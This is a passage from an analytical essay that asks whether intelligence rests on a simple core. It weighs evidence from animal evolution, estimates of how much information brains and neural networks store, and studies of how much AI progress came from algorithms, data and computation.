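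The dates are strong evidence against a single late mutation that switched on the modern mind, but much weaker evidence against a simple core. A general learner that kept growing would also acquire abilities one after another, and a long time might pass between gaining an ability and discovering a particular use for it. For example, *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026) reports that hunter-gatherers in Central Europe carved sequences of marks that could hold about as much information as the earliest forerunners of writing in Mesopotamia. People therefore had this capacity some 35,000 years before anyone used it to write.

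### How culture could make the change look sudden

Recent human history still looks like an explosion on an evolutionary timescale. Constantin points out that a cultural feedback loop could cause this without any simple mechanism in the brain. Better learners preserve more techniques, which bring more food and larger groups. Good learners then do even better under those conditions and have more people to learn from.

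A toy calculation with made-up rates shows how a tiny improvement in copying can turn steady loss into rapid growth. Suppose each useful technique leaves an average of 0.99 working copies or improvements in the next generation. After 400 generations, or 10,000 years, less than 2 percent of the original stock is left. If the average is 1.01, the stock grows more than fiftyfold in the same time. Better copying could come from one simple change in the brain, from many small ones, or from people living closer together, so we can't infer the cause from the explosion alone.

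This loop depends on culture in Henrich's sense. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) summarises his view as a shared "cultural brain". Other loops don't need culture. The psychologists Celeste Kidd and Steven Piantadosi proposed one in which helpless babies need clever parents, who have larger brains, so their own babies must be born earlier and more helpless. Scientific American's *Does a Newborn's Helplessness Hold the Key to Human Smarts?* describes the idea as hotly disputed.

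*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) uses a related point to criticise comparisons between human evolution and AI training. For most of evolution, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, and only slight changes in its species' genes remained. Culture then let humans pass on much of what they learned. The human leap may therefore have depended on removing a limit that AI developers never faced in the same form, since they can save and copy a trained network's weights.

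### Crows and octopuses

*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* lists capuchin monkeys, elephants, whales and some birds as animals that independently evolved abilities much like those of apes, although their brains have different architectures. This suggests that intelligence does not depend on one rare design, because such a design would probably have appeared in only one branch of the animal kingdom.

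Corvids (crows and their relatives) are the best-studied case. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and their brains have no six-layered cortex. Yet New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, and Cantlon and Piantadosi report that corvids learn nested sequences at least as well as macaques. A raven has 1.2 billion neurons in the region that does the work of a cortex, not far below a macaque's 1.7 billion. This supports the idea that capacity matters more than how the tissue is arranged. It also makes Mountcastle's column look less essential, since these birds do all this without the standard mammalian version.

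Birds and mammals may still have inherited an important part of their learning method from a common ancestor. Both have a dopamine system and similar structures for learning from reward, and some circuits in the bird brain resemble cortical ones. Crows therefore show that intelligence doesn't require a cortex, but not that evolution invented a general learning algorithm twice.

Octopuses provide a more independent test. Our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms. It can open jars and find its way through mazes, and one species carries coconut shells to use as shelters. But most octopuses live for only a year or two, alone, and never meet their parents, so they can't build up a culture. It is also much harder to compare octopuses' abilities with apes'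 than to compare crows' with apes', because few tests suit both octopuses and apes.

"How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?" (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) explains why clever animals such as crows and octopuses are better evidence than humans about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Even if human-level intelligence almost never evolves, anyone who asks about it must live on a planet where it did, so our existence is weak evidence of how hard it is to evolve. But we could have existed on a planet without clever crows or octopuses, so finding them here is evidence that evolution can reach their level without extraordinary luck. The argument doesn't extend to the last step, from a clever animal to one that builds rockets, because the only species we know to have taken it is our own.

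## How much information a capable mind holds, and where it comes from

Neuron counts measure a brain's storage capacity, not how much an adult has stored in it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate this capacity by multiplying about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, by 5 bits of adjustable strength each, which gives 5 × 10^14 bits, or roughly 50 terabytes. They consider this a vast overestimate of what a brain needs to store, because it assumes that any combination of strengths would make a working brain. Estimates based on what people remember and do are at least ten thousand times smaller.

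### What people remember

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated from memory tests, rather than from synapses, that an adult retains about 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) from experience.

One of Landauer's methods used tests in which people see many pictures and later say which ones are familiar. Suppose the brain stored each picture as a random code. With 1,000 pictures and 10-bit codes, about 62 percent of new pictures would match an old code by accident and look familiar, compared with only about 6 percent with 14-bit codes. The number of mistakes people make therefore indicates how long the codes must be, and Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per item.

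Another method used the rate at which people form lasting memories. Ralph Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* reports a rate of about two bits a second, whether the material was pictures, words or music. Over seventy years of 16-hour days, that is about 3 billion bits before any forgetting.

These methods count only the bits someone needs to pass a particular test. A person who recognises a photograph may also know who took it and why. Landauer told a critic that he had estimated how much people remember, not the capacities that underlie their thinking.

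Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, looked at knowledge of English in more detail. For each part of the language, they estimated how uncertain a learner is at the start and subtracted the uncertainty left in an adult.

| Part of the language | Best guess in bits | How they estimated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech sounds | 750 | 50 sounds at 15 bits each |
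| Forms of words | 400,000 | 40,000 words and idioms at 10 bits each |
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 | 300 bits for each word |
| Frequencies of words | 80,000 | 2 bits for each word |
| Syntax | 697 | Choosing the right structure for 111 varied sentences |

The total is about 12.5 million bits. Meaning makes up 96 percent of it and is the least certain part. The figure of 300 bits per word assumes that a word's meaning is a region in a space of 300 dimensions and that a learner needs one bit to narrow down each dimension. If children were born with all 40,000 concepts and only had to match them to words, they would need about 554,000 bits. The upper estimate for meaning is 40 million bits.

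The syntax figure covers only how words group together, not rules such as subject-verb agreement. Even a hundredfold error in that figure would hardly change the total. Most of what a child has to learn about a language is what its words mean, although linguists have argued for decades about whether grammar is innate.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimated how fast people can act on information. A skilled typist copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English carries about one bit per character, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. Memorising a shuffled pack of cards means taking in 226 bits. A record holder did this in 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits a second. Reading and recognising objects are a few times faster than typing.

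At 10 bits a second, thirty years of 16-hour days come to

10 × 57,600 × 365 × 30 ≈ 6.3 × 10^9 bits

This is about 0.8 gigabytes, six times Landauer's figure, and it assumes that the person never forgets anything.

The senses take in far more. Each of the eye's 6 million cone cells can transmit about 270 bits a second, which makes 1.6 billion bits a second for one eye. Even one billion bits a second would add up to about 80 petabytes over the same thirty years, a hundred million times the behavioural total.

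The sensory rate counts every change in light that a cell can register, so it measures the raw information available to a learner. The behavioural rate counts only differences that affect the outcome of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't. This rate measures how fast a person can turn the raw information into choices. Neither rate measures what stays in memory.

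A brain might also learn from the sensory stream without the person noticing. Zheng and Meister doubt that this adds much, citing kittens that grew up seeing only stripes within about 20 degrees of vertical. The kittens' visual cortex adjusted, but narrowing the possible angles from 180 degrees to 40 takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This example is too simple to settle the matter, because the range of angles is one of the plainest facts about a visual scene. An artificial network that learns to recognise objects has to adjust millions of weights, even when it uses the same detectors everywhere in the picture. So 0.8 gigabytes is a reasonable ceiling for what people learn deliberately, but it could be too low for skills like seeing.

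### A short program and a very large file

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spent years writing the shortest language-model programs he can. His 2015 script for an older kind of network took about 112 lines. His *microgpt*, published in February 2026, trains and runs a small GPT, the type of transformer behind ChatGPT, in 200 lines of Python. At forty characters a line, that is 64,000 bits. The script uses only Python's standard library, which has no ready-made machine learning routines, so it is a fair example of algorithmic simplicity. Its model has 4,192 weights and learns from 32,000 names to invent new ones.

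Karpathy wrote of his script that "everything else is just efficiency". This is nearly true of the method for training a network to predict text, though "efficiency" here includes whatever makes the method affordable. The script also leaves out training on tasks with rewards, which developers use for today's models.

The method produces something much bigger at full scale. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights that take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison. That is about 200 million times the size of Karpathy's script. Moonshot trained its predecessor, K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At four characters a token, that is about 62 terabytes of text.

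Karpathy's nanochat project falls in between. Its default run trains about 561 million weights on roughly 24 gigabytes of text. A 12-hour run trains a larger network that slightly outperforms GPT-2.

### How many bits a weight holds

The size of a model's file gives only an upper limit on what the model has learned. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much information a weight can store by training networks on random strings. These strings have no pattern, so a network can predict them only by memorising them.

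Each string had 64 tokens chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits they would need to write down each string using the network's predictions. If a string took 100 bits instead of 704, the network had stored 604 bits about it. They gave each network more and more strings until the total number of bits stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight.

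Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision wasn't used for memorization. The networks in this test had at most 20 million weights, and results vary with the set-up. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found about 2 bits per weight with invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random labels.

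At 3.6 bits per weight, nanochat's default model could store about 250 megabytes, or a hundredth of the size of its training text. It can't memorise most of that text, so it has to learn patterns that many passages share. Morris and colleagues found that once they trained a network on more real text than it could hold, it memorised less about each passage and got better at predicting new ones.

A network may hold less information than it has room for. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much information training puts into a network. In its setup, an imagined sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained student network.

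1. Both copies generate the same list of candidate texts, using a shared random seed.
2. The sender also has a teacher network that is learning from real data. The sender uses it to choose one candidate, and transmits only that candidate's number in the list.
3. Both copies of the student train on the chosen text, so they stay identical, and the process repeats.

If the student already predicts what the teacher does, almost any candidate will do and the number is short. The list of numbers is enough to rebuild the trained student, and its length is approximately

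L ≈ Σ KL(Q ‖ P), added over all training steps

Here KL measures, in bits, how far the student's predictions P are from the teacher's predictions Q.

For language models with the usual balance of size and data, this estimate came to about 1 bit per weight, and bits per weight fell as the models grew. Larger networks also needed fewer bits in total than smaller ones to reach the same performance. A bigger model may therefore contain a simpler solution, so the number of weights can be a misleading measure of informational complexity. The method doesn't subtract what the student model has forgotten, so the true content could be smaller still. But rebuilding the network from the list takes about as much computation as training it did.

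At this rate of about one bit per weight, a model with a billion weights would hold about 125 megabytes, which is also Landauer's estimate of how much a person remembers. The model and the person store different things, but the amounts evidently don't differ by a factor of millions.

### A small cognitive core

Much of what a large model stores is facts, which don't compress. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights. A person can reason well while knowing only a tiny fraction of those facts.

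Karpathy uses the term *cognitive core* for a model stripped of encyclopedic knowledge that can still reason and look up whatever else it needs. In 2025 he guessed that a billion weights might eventually be enough. He thinks current models are so large mainly because compressing random web pages, which are mostly junk, takes many weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, a core that size could hold at most 450 megabytes.

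Some evidence supports him. Jack Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, removed the parts of a 7-billion-weight model that seemed to store memorised text. The model could no longer recite most of the passages it had memorised, but its scores on logic problems hardly changed. But its arithmetic also got worse, so reasoning and memory aren't fully separate. Small models have also improved quickly. Alibaba reported in 2025 that a Qwen model with 4 billion weights rivalled one with 72 billion from the year before. This shows that the ability can fit in relatively few weights, but because the small model had learned partly from larger ones, it doesn't show that the ability takes little training to find.

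### Puzzle solvers with almost no knowledge

The ARC puzzles allow a more extreme test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Isaac Liao and Albert Gu built CompressARC (2025), a network with 76,000 weights and no training before it is given a puzzle. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and searches for the shortest description of the whole puzzle, including the missing answer. The description consists of a code that the network turns into grids and a list of corrections to those grids. The network adjusts its weights and the code to make the description shorter. Because the answer grid is unknown, corrections to it don't count toward the length, and the network fills it in with whatever the shortest description produces. With about 20 minutes per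 puzzle on a gaming graphics card, CompressARC solved 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC.

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published at Samsung in October 2025, has only two layers and 7 million weights. It writes a draft answer, then runs the same two layers repeatedly to improve the draft and its working notes. It scored 45 percent on the first version of ARC and 8 percent on the harder second version, beating several large language models of the time.

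Both systems relied on information that their weight counts don't include. Liao and Gu built knowledge of the puzzles into their network by designing it so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours makes no difference. The Tiny Recursive Model trained on the worked examples from the test puzzles, with up to a thousand altered copies of each. Both systems work only on the kind of puzzle their designers had in mind. They show that a few million weights are enough for some abstract reasoning, but not that the same weights would also be enough for choosing which problem to work on or understanding a question in English.

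Large models have since overtaken them. By February 2026 the best had reached 96 percent on the first version and about 85 percent on the second. A third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The leading models scored below 1 percent at launch, but developers have since released several generations of stronger models.

### Learning from a child's share of words

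A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13. K2's training text contained more than 100,000 times as many. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version.

The organisers tested simple understanding as well as grammar, which they tested with pairs of sentences where only one is correct. They found that the best entries of 2023 outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Those entries were trained on the same text many times. In the second year, entries that used more computation tended to do better. Attempts to imitate childhood by starting with easy text mostly failed.

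A general learning method can acquire most of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child hears, though it may need far more repetition. This fits Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate that syntax takes very few bits. Similarly, in 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained networks with fewer than 10 million weights to write fluent stories using the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. But no model trained on only 100 million words can yet hold a job or follow a long argument, and many 13-year-olds can follow a long argument.

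Children learn from more than words. Yann LeCun estimates that about 10^14 bytes reach a four-year-old's brain through the eyes, roughly as much as the text that trains the largest language models. If all of that counts, children don't learn from less data than the models do. But blind children learn to speak and reason well without visual input, so vision can't explain most of why children need fewer words than language models.

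In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera on a child's head, together with the words the child heard. The network had no built-in knowledge specific to language. When it had to choose which of four pictures matched a word, it was right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The test covered only 22 concepts, all visible things such as balls and cars, so it doesn't show how children learn a word like "promise".

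In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy gives another explanation for the gap, *model collapse*, in which a model trained on its own output becomes less and less varied. People can learn from their own thoughts about what they have read, but a language model trained this way tends to repeat itself.

### How a short program can produce something worth learning

In Kolmogorov's terms, a computation can't produce more information than its program and input contain, so learning from one's own thoughts looks impossible. On that measure, AlphaGo Zero holds almost nothing beyond the rules of Go and a short training program. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this is the wrong measure for a learner that can't run every computation. They propose *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing time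 can extract from data.

Take some data X and a time limit T. Among all programs that can predict X within the limit, find the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to write down the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the remaining randomness. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program that predicts even odds does as well as any other. A sequence that repeats 01 forever also has almost none. The same is true of the output of a good pseudorandom generator, even though a short program produced it, because no learner with a realistic time limit can find the pattern.

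Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. A rough estimate of the information a network has absorbed is the area between its error curve during training and its final error. Suppose the error falls in a straight line from 5 bits a token to 3 over a million tokens and then stays there. The area is half of 2 × 1,000,000, so the network has absorbed about a million bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that this area is roughly an upper bound on the length of a description of the trained weights. Finzi and colleagues also use a more rigorous teacher-student method, which usually gives a figure several times lower.

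Their clearest experiment uses rows of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify the rule. The researchers ran a rule for 48 steps and trained networks to predict the last row from the first.

| Rule | What it produces | What the network learned |
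| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | A simple repeating pattern | Very little, and it soon predicted perfectly |
| 30 | Apparent noise | Almost nothing, however long it trained |
| 54 | Moving shapes that collide | A great deal, and it kept improving |

All three rules are equally short. For rule 54, a network without enough computation to work through all 48 steps has to learn which shapes exist, how fast they move and what happens when they meet. The rule contains no separate instructions for any of this. A different network, given enough computation to work through the steps one by one, apparently found the short rule itself, and the measured epiplexity suddenly dropped. So how much a learner needs to store can depend on how much it can compute.

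Self-play works in the same way. A player with unlimited time could search every continuation from the rules of chess and wouldn't need to know any openings or tactics. A real player has to store them because it can't repeat that search at every move. A short program could regenerate AlphaGo Zero's weights, but only by repeating the training, so the weights contain a lot of information for anyone who doesn't have time to do that.

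The same could be true of mathematics, where a few axioms lead to theorems and methods that take centuries to find. A mind can therefore get some of its content by computing instead of observing, but it can't work out arbitrary facts this way, such as what a French word means.

Finzi and colleagues have proved only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, which is very slow growth. The large values come from experiments with particular networks. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that calculating epiplexity for every batch of data during training takes too much computation, so developers can't easily use it as a goal.

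Of the real data the researchers measured, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games. More than 99 percent of the information in small photographs was unpredictable detail. The high epiplexity of text may help explain why training on it produces such broad abilities. But a large amount of structure isn't necessarily useful. The researchers gave one network the final position of each chess game before the moves, so it had to work out how the game got there. It learned more than a network that saw the moves first and was better at judging who was winning, but it was no better at finding the best move in chess puzzles.

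## Whether AI advanced through few ideas, many ideas or more computation

A short training program produces a capable model only if it gets enough data and computation. So AI could have improved because engineers found better programs, collected better data or paid for larger training runs, and the field's history shows roughly how much each contributed. If a few compact ideas produced most of the progress, that would support the view that intelligence has a simple core. If the progress took thousands of separate inventions, it would look more like Minsky's picture of a mind made of many parts, except that engineers rather than evolution supplied them.

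### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

*Algorithmic progress* means reaching the same performance with less computation. Researchers measure it by comparing how much training computation models needed in different years to reach the same test score. If models needed 100 units in 2023 and 10 in 2024, efficiency rose tenfold. The name is misleading because many estimates also include computation saved by better training data.

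The estimates range from about 1.6 times a year, in Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), to a possible 60 times a year, in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). Anson Ho and colleagues estimated about 3 times a year in 2024, and Ho gave a best guess of 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates count different things.

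| Gain per year | Models | What counts as an improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6× | One small network, 2019–2026 | Changes to its design and training, on fixed data |
| 3× | Language models, 2012–2023 | Anything that helps in pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict text |
| 10× | Recent language models | Better methods and data in all stages of training |
| 16× to 60× | Language models, 2023–2025 | Anything that lets a later model match an earlier one with less training computation |

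Gundlach's figure comes from a public competition to train a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Because the network's size and the data stay fixed, his estimate leaves out gains from better data and from methods that help only larger networks.

Scher measured how fast the computation needed to match an earlier score fell. For each of a dozen scores on an index of ten tests, he drew a line through the models that had each reached it with less computation than any before. Later models can learn from the output of stronger ones, so matching an old score takes much less computation than setting a new record. Many also do extra computation when they answer a question, which his method doesn't count.

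His lines are also uneven. At one score, the computation needed fell by half in a year, and at another it fell 30,000-fold. The steepest line started with Grok 3, which xAI had trained with an enormous amount of computation. Scher estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, but algorithms had not improved that much in a week.

A critic objected that the headline figure depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers seem to have used extra computation to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher excluded the two models, his weighted average fell from 57 times a year to 44, but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result. The objection therefore weakens the figure of 60, but the recalculated figures are still far above 3.

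The estimate of 3 has problems too, because Ho and his colleagues assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Ho now calls this clearly false and says that correcting it could make the growth rate as much as nine times lower.

### Taking a transformer apart

The 2024 estimate implied that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. They built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same error.

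| Component | What it does | Saving from the better version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation function | Transforms the signals inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Position encoding | Records the order of the words | 1.44× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how large the adjustments to the weights are over time | less than 1.05× |
| Normalisation | Keeps signals within a workable range | 1.87× |
| Optimiser | Decides how to adjust each weight | 1.67× |

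Even these savings overlap. Multiplying the savings from four components tested separately predicted that together they would save a factor of 3.55, but when the team replaced all four at once, the saving was only a factor of 1.33. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. The parts of each design suit one another, so swapping only one exaggerates its contribution.

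At this small scale, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, together cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. The team then included other researchers' estimates of the savings from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the network for each token. That brought the total to a factor of about 76, still 290 times too small.

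### A gain that grows with scale

Their proposed explanation is that some ideas save more computation in larger training runs. To test this, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each. In the formulas below, C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. E is the prediction error minus 1.9, which they assume is the lowest error any model could reach, because text is never fully predictable.

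LSTM: E = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Early transformer: E = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

A transformer that trains with 10^18 operations has an E of about 1.873. To find what an LSTM needs for the same error, we solve 39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 1.873. The answer is about 6.2 × 10^19 operations, or 62 times as many. The same calculation at other scales gives:

| Operations the transformer uses | Operations an LSTM would need | Ratio |
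| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^18 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 62 |
| 10^20 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 280 |
| 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 |

The transformer has the same design in every row, but its advantage grew about ninetyfold between the first row and the last.

Another idea whose benefit grows with scale is a rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into the network. With 100 times the computation, their rule makes the network about 29 times larger but uses only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that both should grow about equally, which here means roughly tenfold each. Correcting the rule made little difference to small training runs, but at the scale of 2023 runs it reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7.

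Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of about 3,360 times by 2023, or nearly twelve doublings. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction together supplied more than ten of those doublings, or 88 percent. The difference between 3,360 and the estimated 22,000 might come from better data, smaller inventions or errors in either estimate.

This makes the yearly rate of progress depend on which older design is used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains ever larger versions of one modern mixture-of-experts model and changes nothing else. The model's efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers, because the team assumes the new design is twice as efficient as those at every size. A graph of steady algorithmic progress therefore doesn't show that people are steadily finding new algorithms.

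The result supports algorithmic simplicity in the learning algorithm, since a transformer fits in Karpathy's 200 lines and the Chinchilla correction is a rule about proportions. It also supports structural simplicity, because a larger transformer mostly has more and wider copies of the same layers. But the networks had at most 29 million weights, and the team had to extrapolate the curves across four or five factors of ten to reach the training runs of 2023. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller than the team measured, the total could range from 485 to about 36,000, even when the curves are made to match the measured error at 10^16 operations.

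The savings from mixture-of-experts may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one estimate that it cuts the computation needed by a factor of seven at 10^22 operations, and another that it does so by a factor of twenty at 10^20. In both estimates, the saving grows with computation. If that is right, a few ideas explain even more of the total savings than Gundlach and colleagues thought.

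### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues didn't experiment with data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small networks that combined seven published designs with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They report that, in runs of 10^19 operations, newer text reduced the computation needed 12-fold and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The newer collections covered far more of the web, and their makers filtered them more carefully.

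Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that forecasters credit algorithms with gains that come from data. This fits Lenat's belief that knowledge is the bottleneck, and it counts against the idea that the trained mind is informationally simple. But the ratio may not hold for the largest models. A small network can store little, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text, even if the average quality is lower.

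Savings in computation also understate what the designs contributed. Patel and his co-author point out that very large training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory, and that much of the work on models went into preventing this. A method that saves no computation in a small run can make a large one possible. Today's systems therefore depend on more ideas than the ones that made them efficient.

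### How much computation explains

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed existing models instead of running experiments. They collected the training computation of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then estimated how much of each score came from computation, methods available to all developers when the model was released, the developer's own methods, and factors specific to the model.

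Computation explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The best model early in the period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30 percent after correction for guessing, and the best at the end, GPT-4.5, scored 85 percent. By the paper's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much computation. Over the same period, methods that spread across the whole field improved performance only as much as a 7.5-fold increase in computation would have.

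Methods mattered much more away from the frontier. Computation explained only about a third of the differences in score across all 809 models. Some developers could reach a given score with one-sixtieth of the computation that others would need. Among the large developers, the computation needed to reach a score of 15 percent fell about fiftyfold.

The exact share for the frontier is uncertain because it relies on an outsider's estimate of GPT-4.5's training computation, which OpenAI hasn't published. The total improvement was 2.5 points on a transformed scale. In the paper's equation, computation added 2.9 points, and GPT-4.5's inefficiency for an OpenAI model offset some of that gain. If the estimate is ten times too high, computation would have added about 2.1 points, still most of the improvement. Leaving out the models with outside estimates also gave similar results.

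A more serious limit is that Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into the later training of a smaller model. So the percentage from Mertens and colleagues describes a period when developers advanced mainly through larger training runs, and it may not hold afterward.

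Their result supports structural simplicity, since adding more of much the same thing kept improving scores. It provides little evidence for or against algorithmic simplicity, because a long and intricate program could also improve with more computation. If anything, it suggests that the method needs a lot of computation to run, since it took a 5,000-fold increase to improve scores this much.

### What Byrnes thinks the term covers

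In February 2026 Byrnes published *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws heavily on Gundlach and colleagues. He sorts the improvements into five kinds.

1. Changes to the core learning algorithm. Apart from the transformer itself and good settings for it, he thinks these have saved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.
2. Methods that let a model handle much longer texts. He considers these very important but doesn't know how to measure them.
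3. Engineering for particular chips and sizes of model. This work never ends, but it has a ceiling, because a chip can't run at more than 100 percent of its capacity.
4. Better data, including material from paid experts and from stronger models.
5. Changes that don't fit a measure of efficiency, such as learning from human ratings, learning from problems with checkable answers, and handling images.

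Byrnes uses this list to dispute a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that algorithmic progress had reached a factor of about 4 a year. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that its training runs now use 40 percent of their capacity instead of 60. If its engineers get back to 60 percent, training becomes 1.5 times as fast, but someone who has already counted the new chips shouldn't count this as well. A reader's figures support him, since large training runs used about 30 percent of capacity in 2019 and about 40 percent in 2024 and 2025.

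Byrnes also checked his account against Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold drop could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. He chose these numbers to show that his account is possible, so they aren't separate evidence for it.

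The strongest reply came from a commenter who wanted to count the later stages of training as algorithmic progress. These stages save computation, since a small model that has been through them can outperform a much larger one that has only learned to predict text. Learning from problems with checkable answers also enabled models to do advanced mathematics and long programming tasks, which were far beyond GPT-3. Ho and a colleague estimated that the first reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from ten times more pretraining. Byrnes answered that the popular exponential estimates weren't measuring these stages, and that he didn't mean the stages were unimportant.

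Both are right, but they answer different questions. We should count only what the claimed rate of 3 or 4 times a year was supposed to measure when we judge whether it is correct, but we have to include the later stages when we ask how many ideas today's AI needed. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes four main approaches since 2018: adapting a model to each task, giving a large model examples in its prompt, training it on instructions and human feedback, and building models that reason and use tools.

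That adds only a little to the list of important ideas. The core of learning from checkable problems can be described in a few sentences: the model attempts a problem many times, its answers are checked, and training makes whatever led to correct ones more likely. The problems themselves are far longer than this description. Like pretraining, the later stages therefore combine a fairly short procedure with a very large amount of material.

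Byrnes takes the history of language models as modest evidence that researchers who work on one kind of system soon get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. He expects this to happen again after someone discovers the missing core, though he accepts that the analogy is weak. He says forecasting language models isn't why the subject interests him.

### What this record can't rule out

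Although a few ideas were enough, given vast computation, a better idea may still exist. Someone who had studied only LSTMs in 2016 could have correctly found that larger ones did better and that most adjustments made little difference, but the transformer appeared the following year.

Extrapolated to Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 operations, the fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need about 1,600 times as much computation as an early transformer. If the extrapolation holds, this single change of design is a precedent for the thousandfold reduction in computation that he expects.

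But the transformer's advantage was below tenfold in the smallest runs and became enormous only in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues note that such ideas are hard to recognise before someone spends heavily on testing them. If the missing core is similar, a researcher with one gaming graphics card could run it and see nothing remarkable. Byrnes expects a different kind of algorithm, whose strength would be clear with little computation, but the history of language models contains no example of one.

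The absence of a rival method from leading products isn't strong evidence that no better one exists, either. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the major laboratories won't risk a new approach while the current one still improves with more computation. So a better algorithm could exist in some form even if no one has trained it at full scale.

### Where the known recipe stands in late 2026

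In October 2018 Google's BERT, an early transformer, set records on reading tests but couldn't write a coherent paragraph. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems without using tools. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, measured a roughly fourfold jump in scores on the third version.

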